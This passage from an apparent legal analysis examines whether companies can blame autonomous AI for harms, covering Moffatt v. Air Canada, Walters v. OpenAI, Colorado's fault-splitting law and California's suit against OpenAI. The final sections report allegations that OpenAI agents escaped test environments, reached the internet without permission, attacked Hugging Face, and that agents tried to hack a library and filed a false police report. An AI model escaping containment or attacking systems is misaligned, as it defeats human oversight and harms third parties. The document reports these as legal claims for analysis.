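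Utah passed a similar but narrower rule in 2024. A business there can't defend itself against certain consumer-protection charges by saying that generative AI made the illegal statement or committed the illegal act. Texas has a different kind of law. It took effect on the same day as California's and, according to Baker Botts, emphasizes intentional misconduct over harmful results. Arguing that an AI acted by itself might help a defendant more in Texas, since a company that didn't expect its AI's behavior presumably didn't intend it.

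### An airline's chatbot and a radio host

Both the Assembly and Senate committees illustrated the autonomy defense with a Canadian dispute. In 2022 Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's chatbot while planning a trip to his grandmother's funeral. According to the chatbot, he could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterward. The airline required customers to apply before the flight, so it refused him the discount. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02, including fees.

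The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis reproduces a news report in which Air Canada calls its chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions." But the passage from the decision in the Assembly analysis shows that tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote those words to sum up the airline's position. Rivers rejected that position, and his summary may have made the best-known example of the autonomy defense sound bolder than it was. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives," including a chatbot. That would be a weak argument even about a human employee, since companies are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers on the job.

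Rivers called the argument "a remarkable submission." He considered the chatbot part of the airline's website and held the airline responsible for all the information there. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason for a customer to have to check one part of the site against another. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal, though his reasoning would be easy to apply to the pharmacy's chatbot.

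OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) without claiming that ChatGPT is responsible for its own output. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT generated a summary that falsely described the lawsuit as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Riehl soon found that this was untrue and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 the trial court ruled for the company without a trial.

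The court held that a reader in Riehl's position couldn't reasonably have taken the summary as fact, partly because OpenAI had warned that ChatGPT could produce false information. It treated those warnings, along with OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors, as evidence that the company hadn't been careless. Walters also lost because he couldn't show that he was entitled to any damages.

OpenAI didn't have to deny here that its product had generated the falsehood, because it could say it had warned people that the product can "hallucinate." A known failure rate is damaging evidence if a company keeps it quiet, as in the pharmacy case, but disclosing it can partly protect the company.

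This protection is strongest when the harm depends on someone believing the chatbot. A false statement damages a reputation only if someone takes it seriously, and Riehl didn't. Moffatt believed what he read and lost money. The toddler couldn't read a warning, and the wrong dose would have made him just as ill even if his father had read one.

Defamation cases like Walters's also depend on how careful the company was or what it knew, and fraud usually requires an intent to deceive. The Assembly committee asks how these claims can work when an AI makes the false statement. A company can answer such claims by saying that nobody on its staff knew what the AI would write. Section 1714.46 probably doesn't prevent this argument, which gives the company some of the benefit of an autonomy defense.

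### Dividing fault in Colorado

The AI company and the pharmacy would each gain more by blaming the other than by blaming the chatbot. Colorado's SB 26-189, due to apply from 1 January 2027, sets a rule for disputes of this kind, but only in discrimination cases. The law replaces an earlier AI act that the state never implemented (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. If such a decision is illegally discriminatory, the developer and the deployer are each liable in proportion to their fault, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*. Suppose a rejected job applicant wins $100,000, and the court finds the developer 70% at fault for training its tool on biased records and the employer 30% at fault for ignoring complaints. The developer owes $70,000 and the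 employer owes $30,000, because the court divides all of the fault between them and assigns none to the software.

If the developer is bankrupt, the applicant may be unable to collect the $70,000 the developer owes, because the new law doesn't extend joint and several liability beyond what other laws provide. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists joint and several liability as the rule under the old act, so the change favors solvent companies over victims.

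A developer isn't liable if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer didn't intend. That gives developers a reason to define the intended use narrowly in the manual. But Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* indicates that documentation, marketing and advertising all count toward the intended use, so a developer couldn't easily rely on a cautious manual if its salespeople had promised something else.

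The law also cancels contract terms that would make one firm pay for another's discriminatory conduct. Developers and deployers will therefore have less freedom in these cases to divide blame by contract, which Nguyen, Xu and colleagues assumed they could do.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in asks a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). It doesn't ask for compensation for Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers dangers to the community as a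 whole.

Attorney General Bonta blames press coverage and OpenAI's "self-serving statements" for the talk of "rogue" AI, which he dismisses as fantasy. He calls the break-in "OpenAI's attack" and alleges that it was "entirely foreseeable." At a press conference he added, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," according to Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. His case for foreseeability rests on several allegations:

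- OpenAI had warned about cyberattacks by AI for nearly a decade.
- It knew that its models could find new weaknesses in computer networks and might take destructive or deceptive actions to complete a task.
- It deliberately left out or removed the safeguards of its public products during training and testing.
- In the weeks before the attack, it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped the test environment.

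OpenAI's reports support some of these allegations, including those about the missing safeguards and the early warnings. They conflict with the allegation that OpenAI claims to have learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control, because in OpenAI's timeline it learned this from an internal alert.

Bonta also alleges that the models "do not behave predictably." This is compatible with his claim that the attack was foreseeable, because a company can foresee a type of harm without knowing exactly how it will happen. But calling the attack "entirely" foreseeable may be too strong. The warnings that staff saw in May and June showed that agents could get onto the internet without permission. They are weaker evidence that anyone should have expected hundreds of agents to attack another company. Bonta will probably describe the foreseeable harm broadly, as damage from badly contained hacking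 agents, while OpenAI has a reason to describe it narrowly.

The deception claim depends much less on what the agents did. The state alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments but broke its own internal policies. If a company promises to monitor its tests and doesn't, the promise is false whether or not any agent misbehaves. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the state's argument that OpenAI's technology may be new, but California already had laws against harming and deceiving the public.

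Section 1714.46 might not apply to this lawsuit because it concerns harm "to the plaintiff," and the plaintiff is the people of California, not Hugging Face. A judge would also probably decide the case without a jury, as is usual for these claims in California. Reports that the agents "went rogue," such as The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), should therefore matter less than they might in an injury case.

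In its statement to the press, OpenAI didn't argue that the AI had acted by itself, though its lawyers may take a different position in court. Boone reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's technical reports and stronger safeguards. If every lab has the same problem, OpenAI may not have been unusually careless. But OpenAI would have trouble arguing that nobody could have foreseen the problem if every lab had identified it before July.

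Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents such as an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits allege that agents "escaped" from OpenAI's test environments and that the companies' AI models acted "without human control." Like California, they use the AI's independence as part of their case against the companies.
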